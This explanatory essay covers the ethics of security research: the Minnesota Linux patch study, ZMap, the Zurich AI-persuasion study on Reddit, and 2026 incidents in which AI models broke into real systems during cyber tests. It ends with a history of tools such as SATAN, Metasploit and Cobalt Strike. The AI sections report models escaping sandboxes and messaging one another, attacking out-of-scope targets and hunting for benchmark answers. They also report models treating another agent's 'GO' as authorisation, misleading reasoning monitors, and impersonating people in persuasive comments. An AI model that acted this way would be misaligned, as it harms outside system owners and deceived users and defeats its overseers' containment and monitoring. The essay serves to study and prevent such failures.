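None of the three bad patches went into the kernel. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper, later examined the patches and concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. IEEE S&P (2021) found that the maintainers had turned down the bad patches for various reasons, not necessarily because they had seen the flaws. A fourth patch was correct and went into the kernel, and a fifth had nothing to do with the study. One patch reviewer, whom the researchers accused of missing a flaw, complained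 in a comment below Corbet's *Looking back at the UMN episode* (2021) that it wasn't a flaw.

Three patches could not have shown much anyway. Even if maintainers accepted 63% of such patches, they would still turn down all three about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

### The ethics board, the ban and the withdrawn paper

Wu and Lu did not consult their university's institutional review board, which approves research on people before it starts, because they thought they were studying a process and not individuals. The symposium's reviewers ranked the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed up.

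Other researchers objected when Lu posted a summary on Twitter in November 2020. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues told the symposium's chairs in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that Wu and Lu had experimented on people with no sign of ethical approval. The chairs had asked Wu and Lu to go to their university's board. The board determined that the work was not research on human subjects, and the symposium kept the paper.

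The board's determination was weak evidence that the study was ethical. The programme committee later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail, and that the chairs were wrong to request a ruling after the experiment. At that point the board could no longer change the design or protect anyone. Michael Oakes, a senior research official at the university, defended the determination in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), but agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission.

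In April 2021, members of the same group sent more patches, this time to fix bugs that a new tool had found, but the patches were poor. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman thought they were another experiment and began reverting earlier contributions from the university's email addresses. He also banned the whole university from contributing.

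Kroah-Hartman was wrong to suspect that the new patches were another deception. The kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out that the group had deceived nobody that year, and asked whether the Linux side owed an apology too. The study's fake patches had come from Gmail, so removing contributions from university addresses would not have caught them. But the suspicion was a predictable result of the study. Maintainers who learn that a group has disguised bad patches as honest ones have good reason to distrust the next clumsy patch it sends. Kroah-Hartman later apologised for yelling at the researchers.

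More than 80 developers helped recheck the university's past work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*. They reviewed 435 changes. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* (2021) reports that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing, while most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The recheck improved the kernel, but it took time that the maintainers had not planned to spend on it that spring.

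Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April. In their letter to the symposium, they said they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or let it become a model for others (Wu and Lu, 2021).

For 2022, the symposium added a box that authors and reviewers could tick to flag a paper. A standing ethics committee would examine every flagged paper, even if a university board had approved it. The committee could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) found this power at six security conferences by 2026.

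The Linux kernel developers' own documentation includes *Researcher Guidelines*, which let anyone study public code and public emails but require individual developers to agree explicitly before anyone experiments on their behaviour. By working on the kernel, developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but the guidelines state that this agreement does not cover deliberately flawed ones.

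### The Menlo Report's four principles

The programme committee judged the study against the four principles of the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethics for medical and behavioural research, to research on computers and networks. The department has since archived the Menlo Report, but most security conferences still refer authors to it.

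*Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, normally through informed consent. The maintainers had no chance to refuse. Wu and Lu's argument that they studied only a process is hard to accept, partly because of their later reason for withholding the three bad patches. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), which the University of Minnesota published, the researchers said that releasing the patches would reveal who had answered. If publishing them would expose particular people's mistakes, the experiment had tested those people. The principle also protects people who are affected by a study but are not its direct subjects. The committee's members disagreed about whether the maintainers were formally human subjects, but had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of these other people.

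*Beneficence* means keeping probable harm low and making sure the likely benefit justifies it. Wu and Lu relied mainly on sending a prompt warning before anyone applied a bad patch. Linderud and Torres-Arias described how this could fail. Automated systems copy patches from one kernel version to others, and might copy a bad patch without its later correction. This was unlikely with three patches under close watch, but the kernel runs on so many machines that even a small chance mattered. The expected benefit was also small, since Linux developers had told Wu and Lu they already knew bad patches could slip through.

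*Justice* requires a fair division of burdens and benefits. Here the maintainers, who were already short of time, did unpaid work for a study that would give the researchers a paper at a leading conference. Kroah-Hartman then chose to ban contributions from the university, which also affected everyone else there who wanted to contribute to Linux. The ban would have been unfair to them as a lasting penalty, since they had done nothing wrong, but it was easier to defend as a precaution while developers checked the earlier patches.

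*Respect for law and public interest* covers obeying the law, being open about methods and results, and answering for the consequences. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that using false names broke the kernel's documented rules. Wu and Lu reported their findings to Linux developers before submitting the paper. But the symposium's committee said the paper's description of the patches was ambiguous and in places misleading, which made it harder for others to find out whether the experiment had done any damage.

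### Strangers' routers and considerate scanning

Researchers can ask a few dozen maintainers for consent, but they can't ask the owners of several billion addresses when they want to measure the whole internet. Two projects dealt with this problem in very different ways.

In 2012, an anonymous researcher logged in to some 420,000 poorly protected devices and turned them into the Carna botnet, a network of computers controlled without their owners' permission. Each device ran a small program that probed other addresses and sent back the results. In a report published with the data in March 2013, the researcher defended the project by describing its precautions. The program ran at the lowest priority to avoid slowing the device, and disappeared when the device restarted. A text file left on each device explained the project and gave an email address.

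These precautions probably reduced the harm, but the researcher could not know what every device was for or whether it would keep working. Few owners of a home router would find a text file on it. The researcher has never been publicly identified, so nobody could hold them responsible for a device that failed.

The scientific results were also disappointing. Thomas Krenc, Oliver Hohlfeld and Anja Feldmann examined the published data in 2014 and judged the measurements to be real but of doubtful quality, partly because the researcher had left out basic information about how they were made. They also noted that other scientists had already conducted internet censuses of similar or larger size by legitimate means.

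In August 2013, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that can contact every public IPv4 address (the older and more common type of internet address) from one ordinary computer in under 45 minutes. ZMap sends each address a request to open a connection and records whether it gets a reply. It doesn't guess passwords or run anything on the other machine.

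Speed creates its own danger, and ZMap deals with it by visiting the addresses in random order. There are about 3.7 billion of them to scan, so a 45-minute scan sends roughly 1.4 million requests a second. If ZMap went through them in sequence, a small office network with 256 addresses would receive all its requests within a fifth of a millisecond. In random order, they are spread over the whole scan:

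2,700 seconds ÷ 256 ≈ 10.5 seconds between requests.

The ZMap paper also sets out rules for the people who run such scans. They should:

- talk to their own network's administrators first, and check that the scan will not overload that network or its provider;
- identify themselves and explain the scan on a web page at the address it comes from, and in all correspondence;
- offer an easy way to opt out, and act on requests promptly;
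- scan no more widely or often than the research needs, and spread the traffic out.

Durumeric and colleagues ran about 200 scans over a year and heard from 145 of the people they had scanned. They excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals, which together held about 0.11% of public addresses. Fifteen replies were openly hostile, and two recipients retaliated by flooding the researchers' university with traffic.

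Most owners never noticed the scan, so the low rate of opt-outs doesn't prove that everyone else agreed to it. An opt-out is therefore a weak substitute for consent. It is acceptable here mainly because a single connection request is normal traffic for a machine on the public internet. Offering an opt-out would not justify logging in to the same machines.

### AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with people on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without saying that an AI had written them, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The models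 also invented personal histories. One account posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers defended the study by saying that a realistic test of AI persuasion required people not to know about it, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

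Human review of the comments could catch abuse or dangerous advice, but members were still deceived. Someone who had been raped might have replied to the invented survivor with an account of their own experience. The review also didn't address members' objections to having their politics and ethnicity guessed.

Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The faculty's ethics committee had considered the project in 2024 and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the dispute, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies began.

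### Would asking first have spoiled the test?

Both the Minnesota and the Zurich researchers said that they could not tell people in advance. The Minnesota researchers explained in their open letter that maintainers who knew about the study would have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". This is the best argument for skipping consent, and it is partly true, but researchers can hide a test from the people being tested without hiding it from everyone. In the EU's penetration tests of financial firms, for example, management approves the test and the defenders don't know about it.

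Companies use the same arrangement when they send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A reader commenting below *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), on the news site LWN, points out that somebody senior will have approved the exercise, and that staff have probably accepted terms of use that allow it. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu similarly recommend that Linux community leaders approve a study's goals and methods beforehand. Those leaders could also have watched for the bad patches and blocked them.

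Approval from the top works less well for volunteers. Kernel leaders don't employ most maintainers and can't agree to an experiment on their behalf, as a bank's managers can for its staff. The kernel's current guidelines require full disclosure and each developer's own agreement, so a secret test approved only by the leaders would violate them. Leaders can also refuse, and ChangeMyView's moderators said they would have turned down the Zurich study. Some researchers who say that asking would spoil the result may avoid asking because they expect a refusal.

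A researcher could also ask maintainers to volunteer for a study in which a few flawed patches will arrive at unannounced times over the next year. Volunteers are unlikely to stay suspicious of every patch for that long. If the warning does make them more careful, they will miss fewer flawed patches than they otherwise would. So if warned reviewers miss 4 flawed patches out of 20, unwarned reviewers would presumably miss at least as many. That result would have been enough for Wu and Lu, who wanted to show that bad patches could get through. It would not give an exact rate for ordinary reviews, especially since maintainers who volunteer may be more careful than the rest.

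A replica avoids the deception. The symposium's committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have had equal or greater scientific value, with much less potential for harm. Wu and Lu had also collected 138 earlier patches that introduced bugs by accident, so they could have studied real failures without an experiment. In the Reddit case, the forum's moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on copies of ChangeMyView posts and paid evaluators to rate the arguments. Replicas are less realistic, however, because an evaluator can find an argument persuasive without changing a personal belief, and a reviewer in a simulation knows that no real computer depends on the review.

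Debriefing means telling people afterwards what was done to them and why, and ideally letting them withdraw their data. Wu and Lu planned to point out the flaw in each patch immediately, which would protect the kernel, but the symposium's committee noted that they had not debriefed the maintainers about the study. Researchers owe people a debriefing after any secret test, but it can't return the time those people lost, and it comes too late for anyone who would have refused to take part.

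There may still be studies for which none of these methods is enough. American federal rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards. René Mayrhofer, one of the four who complained about the Minnesota paper, wrote on LWN that such exceptions should be very limited and need close oversight by an independent committee. The Minnesota study probably would not have qualified, because the researchers could have used a simulated project instead. In Zurich, a committee reviewed the plan in advance and raised the right objections, but it had no power to stop the study.

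## What happens when a pre-deployment test reaches someone else's system?

The researchers in Minnesota and Zurich chose whom to test, but nobody chose the organisations that AI companies' agents broke into during tests in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases occurred during "pre-deployment cybersecurity testing". The term "pre-deployment" is accurate for the models, but the systems they broke into were in live use. Such a test lacks the system owner's permission, and in the earlier table of deployment and permission it belongs in the top row if classified by the model and the bottom row if classified by the target.

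The label "pre-deployment" can even lose its meaning for the model being tested. Two OpenAI models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so every test of it would count as "pre-deployment".

### Break-ins during hacking exercises

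Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside contractor, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April:

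- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, and attacked a real one with the same name. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
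- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic missed this run in its first search. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

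OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The models found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared, used the service to leave one another messages, and escaped. They seem to have gone to Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used an account at a second company, unnamed in the report, and took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

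Meta and Google have had similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### Tests that were meant to touch the internet

In other cases, the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model access. In a public reply quoted by CNN (2026), Anthropic said the testing took place under "deliberately permissive conditions", with no specific restrictions on internet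 use.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

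Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that in one of these cases Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site and filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing.

The test required the model to act on strangers' live pages, so a better sandbox would not have prevented this. Reading a random page is ordinary use, like Dip and colleagues' queries to public databases. Submitting a form makes work for somebody, and the police invite tips from people who may know something. Anthropic could have let the model read real pages but blocked it from submitting anything.

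### A human tester in the same position

A human penetration tester works from a written scope. If the client shared its name with another company, a competent tester would call the client before testing either one's systems. A tester who attacked the wrong company and kept going after noticing would be breaking the contract and probably the law.

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. An employer who gave a new tester no scope and falsely assured them that everything was pretend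 would deserve much of the blame for what followed.

In July Anthropic put nearly all of the blame there, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this view in September, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers edited the record to make this less plausible, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

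Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The real rates are probably lower, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the situation was fake. Even so, a written scope is clearly not enough to restrain a model and needs a technical limit behind it.

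OpenAI's agents sometimes raised the question of permission themselves but got the answer wrong. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Neither agent had the right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Other agents refused to join in, so a tester can't rely on agents either to refuse or to proceed.

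### Who answers for it?

The laboratory bears the most responsibility because it chose the model, ran it without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and could read everything the model did. It had good reason to test without safeguards, since it wanted to know what the model is capable of, but doing so also made it responsible for containment.

Irregular shares some responsibility in Anthropic's cases because it built the environment and chose the fictional name that matched a real company's. Anthropic says that both firms could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly, but that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right attitude towards the companies that Claude attacked, since they had no contract with either firm and shouldn't have to work out which one misunderstood the other. Anthropic and Irregular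 can divide the costs later.

The tool's author is further from the harm. The ExploitGym paper came out on 11 May, as the programmer Simon Willison notes, two months before the break-in. Its authors did not build OpenAI's sandbox or remove the safeguards from its models. But the way the benchmark worked did affect what the agents did. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up

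198 ÷ 898 ≈ 22%

of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

Some agents also found the ExploitGym paper and code online, and concluded from them that a correct flag would count only if they had found it through the intended flaw. Most already had the flag, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include. A benchmark author can't foresee all of this, but can mark tasks with no known solution, avoid penalizing a model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and state how much isolation the benchmark needs.

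### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

The lack of intent may protect the companies from prosecution, and it makes them less blameworthy than a person who sets out to break in. But the owner has to investigate the intrusion and replace the passwords either way.

The lack of intent also becomes a weaker excuse with each warning, and OpenAI had several. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

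OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. That is believable in a large company, where one team sees the messages and another repairs the server. But the company as a whole had enough information to keep the tests off until someone had connected what its teams knew. If a penetration-testing firm's staff had gone out of scope in May and again in June, the firm would struggle to call a third time in July an accident.

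Anthropic had less warning, because it didn't know about the open connection until it went looking. But it failed to look sooner, though the January run was in its records for about seven months.

### Isolation, monitoring and a way to stop

The easiest precaution is to check that a sealed environment is actually sealed. Before each test, an ordinary program inside the environment can try to contact an outside address that the tester owns, and cancel the test if it gets through. This would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but it would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI has since put more barriers between its sandboxes and the internet, and is investing in automated testing in which its own models attack those barriers. Anthropic has set requirements that contractors must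 meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

Monitoring has to cover every run, because break-ins are rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to the first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. If staff had read a random 1% of the transcripts, their chance of coming across even one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06,

or 6%. It also has to happen while the test is running. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given an alarm plenty of time to work. OpenAI already had software that looked for trouble in its models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

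A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A tester should therefore have at least one monitor that doesn't see the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since built live monitors that block dangerous actions, and found that they reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

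An alarm is of little use if people can talk themselves out of acting on it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense when the possible victims are outsiders and the laboratory loses only some computing time to a false alarm.

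The model also needs a way to stop. The January break-in followed a failed attempt to abort, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

### Telling the owners

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that the question most likely to matter after such an incident is who knew and when. The answers vary widely in these cases.

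| Incident | When it happened | How the company found it | When it told the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on its own network, 19 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Transcript review, 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Further transcripts, August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Its own investigation | 7 October |

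Hugging Face detected its intruder without OpenAI's help. It announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff realized that the model was OpenAI's. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

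The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them without its review. Anthropic identified the cases on a Friday and sent the notices the following Monday. Three days is fast by the standards of coordinated disclosure, but a company whose passwords have leaked needs to change them at once and would rather be told the same day.

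The police in Philadelphia waited much longer. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police still called the delay unacceptable, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes them saying that these "cases involve real victims, grieving families". A detective who took the tip seriously could have spent days on it before anyone explained where it came from.

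### Telling everyone else

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which uncovered break-ins the victims didn't know about. This is the best evidence for disclosing such incidents quickly. Early accounts can be wrong, but companies can correct them. Anthropic's first account was wrong about its models' behaviour, and the company corrected it within six weeks.

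Companies also have an interest in how their own incidents look, so outsiders need access to the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a report on OpenAI's models on the same day that OpenAI published its own. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack, but its October report withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. That seems fair, as long as the owner of each affected system has received the full details.

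American law may not require any of this. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would make large developers report certain serious events, but only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill was drafted before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Read literally, the exemption would cover a test that escaped and damaged another company. Congress could easily narrow it to tests that stay within systems whose owners have agreed to them.

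For now, the companies are limiting themselves. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, locked away the prototype and stopped all training based on it. In late August, its largest planned training run of the kind that produced the prototype was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company went further in October and cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic may now miss faults that appear only on real sites, but the owners of those sites had never agreed to take part in its tests.

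## What happened after earlier security testing tools were released?

OpenAI could block ExploitGym on its own machines, but the author of a public tool can't recall copies people have already made. Authors deciding whether to publish can look at what followed earlier releases. SATAN was free to everyone and only found weaknesses. Metasploit was also free but included working attacks. Cobalt Strike was sold commercially, and its seller checked buyers.

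### SATAN and the warnings of 1995

Security specialist Dan Farmer and programmer Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN) on 5 April 1995. This scanner contacted the computers on a network and reported known weaknesses. The user entered a target in a web browser and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. A heavy scan looked for eleven flaws, such as a file server that shared its files with every computer on the internet. SATAN provided instructions for fixing the flaws it found and did not break into the computers.

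In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalled that he had wanted to know how intruders got into computers but could not find anyone to tell him. So he wrote down every method he could think of. He and Venema published the methods in 1993, with a defence against each, and mentioned in the same paper that they were writing SATAN.

Some people expected the release of SATAN to cause a disaster. One person quoted in the press compared it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, told him he could release the tool only to its customers, make it a company product or not release it at all. He left the company instead.

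Incident response teams were calmer. The CERT Coordination Center (1995) warned that such an easy-to-use scanner raised the threat to sites that had not fixed the flaws, and that somebody might add code to it for breaking in. Australia's team, in an advisory reproduced by Stikvoort (1995) in *SATAN / SANTA*, expected outsiders to probe more sites, deliberately and by accident, and more people to learn about the flaws.

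Farmer and Venema let several computer security response teams try SATAN before its release. The Dutch team announced the tool nine days before the release, and the Australian team published the eleven flaws it checked for, with their remedies, two days before. A team at the US Department of Energy wrote Courtney, a program that detected SATAN's scans and reported their source. Fisher (1995), in *A Look at SATAN*, told administrators that a system's safety depended on who used SATAN on it first.

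The predicted disaster did not happen. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) examined 4,299 incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center from 1989 to 1995. The number of incidents had been growing by at least 41% a year, but it fell slightly in 1995. Scanners appeared in only 2.6% of the records. The Internet Security Scanner (ISS), an older free scanner, appeared in 93 incidents, and SATAN appeared in 21.

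This doesn't prove that SATAN was harmless. ISS had been in the records for about 34 months and SATAN had been public for only nine, so their monthly rates were close:

93 ÷ 34 ≈ 2.7 for ISS, and 21 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.3 for SATAN.

Many victims also kept too few logs to notice a scan. Successful break-ins jumped in June 1995, two months after the release, although a single large incident could have caused the increase.

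Scanners helped some attackers. In September 1995 the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* reported that intruders had taken full control of many systems by using what they learned from ISS scans. In the same notice, the center suggested that administrators run ISS on their own sites and told them where to download it from its server. The center evidently thought defenders were better off with the scanner, even though attackers were using it.

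SATAN also caused trouble for well-meaning users. Its scans could extend from the chosen target to other machines, so a user might scan a stranger's network by mistake. The CERT Coordination Center therefore told users to list which machines to include and exclude. *Technical Observations on SATAN* (Rahe, 1995) quotes an administrator whose university's supercomputer crashed during a heavy scan of the university's own network, although nobody had confirmed the cause. Version 1.1 fixed a flaw in SATAN itself that could disclose a password, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *REVISED SATAN Vulnerability* (1995).

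### Metasploit and working exploits

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed, often to take control. HD Moore's Metasploit, first released in October 2003, came with 11. A user picks an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, the code that will run once the exploit succeeds.

Moore built Metasploit because most public exploits were no use to professional testers, as he explains in *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010). For example, they often relied on fixed memory addresses, so they could fail on a slightly different version of the same program. He also thought security information was becoming harder to get. In *The mind of HD Moore*, he told Roberts that private companies had started to hoard it and that researchers could sell their findings instead of giving them away.

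Moore recalled in Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019) that many people thought Metasploit was unsafe and should not be legal. He also faced pressure not to share exploits, but said on The Decibel Podcast that he refused because only wide publication would make software vendors take security seriously. According to InformationWeek's *Why Metasploit Publishes Hacker Tools*, the project let each exploit's author decide when to publish, and Moore usually waited for a fix unless the vendor was particularly slow.

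Metasploit's second version had 50,000 users, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing* (2008). In 2009 the security company Rapid7 bought the project, kept it open source and hired people to work on it full time, including a quality engineer (Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising*, 2009). *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites it as an ordinary tool for security professionals.

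Attackers also use the security testing tool Metasploit, as they did with BlueKeep, a flaw that let an outsider take over some older Windows computers without a password. Microsoft released a patch in May 2019, and Metasploit published an exploit on 6 September, almost four months later. By default, the exploit only checked whether a target looked vulnerable. To take over the target, a user had to enter details about it by hand, and a wrong entry could crash the computer.

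Microsoft saw crashes of the affected Windows service rise from about 10 to 100 a day, starting the day the exploit was published, and thought the exploit's instability was the likely cause. Some of the crashes may have come from legitimate tests, but their timing makes it hard to argue that publication had no effect. In the autumn, attackers used the exploit to install software that mined cryptocurrency. Many people had feared a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, but none appeared. Nobody knows how many owners finally installed the repair because a working exploit convinced them, or their managers, that the danger was real.

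### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra has owned it since 2020. Testers use it after the first break-in. They place a small program on a computer that fetches commands from a server they control. They can then move through the network as a real intruder would, to see whether the defenders notice.

Companies that sell security testing tools often check a buyer's background, as Happe and Cito (2025) note in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*. Criminals still got hold of one such tool, Cobalt Strike. Most used cracked copies with the licence check disabled, while others tried to buy it through a front. In leaked messages that the journalist Brian Krebs described in 2022, the ransomware gang Conti budgeted $60,000 to get a genuine licence, about half for the licence itself and the rest for a legitimate company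 that would buy it on the gang's behalf.

In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security testing tool, against Ireland's public health service, which had to take its systems offline. Microsoft estimated that hackers had used cracked copies of the tool to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare providers share security information, obtained a US court order against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft explained in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* that it usually targeted the servers behind one family of malware, but this time it helped Fortra remove illegal copies of a legitimate product. The case included copyright claims, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft partners with Fortra and Health-ISAC to fight Cobalt Strike abuse*.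 An author who has released a tool under the MIT licence could hardly do the same, because the licence lets anyone copy and modify it.

Police joined the effort in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. They reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies in 27 countries, and 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that they now got rogue servers taken down less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide.

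The 80% figure comes from the seller, Fortra, and faster takedowns alone could explain much of it if Fortra counted the servers online at a given time. Suppose criminals start 100 servers a week and each stays online for five weeks, so about 500 are online at any moment. If each lasts only one week, about 100 are online, which is 80% fewer, even though criminals are starting just as many. Faster takedowns would still be useful, because a server can do less damage in one week than in five. But some criminals had already turned to other tools, including Sliver, a free open-source alternative, so the fall in Cobalt Strike copies doesn't mean attacks fell by the same amount.

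### AI-driven tools: what has anyone confirmed?

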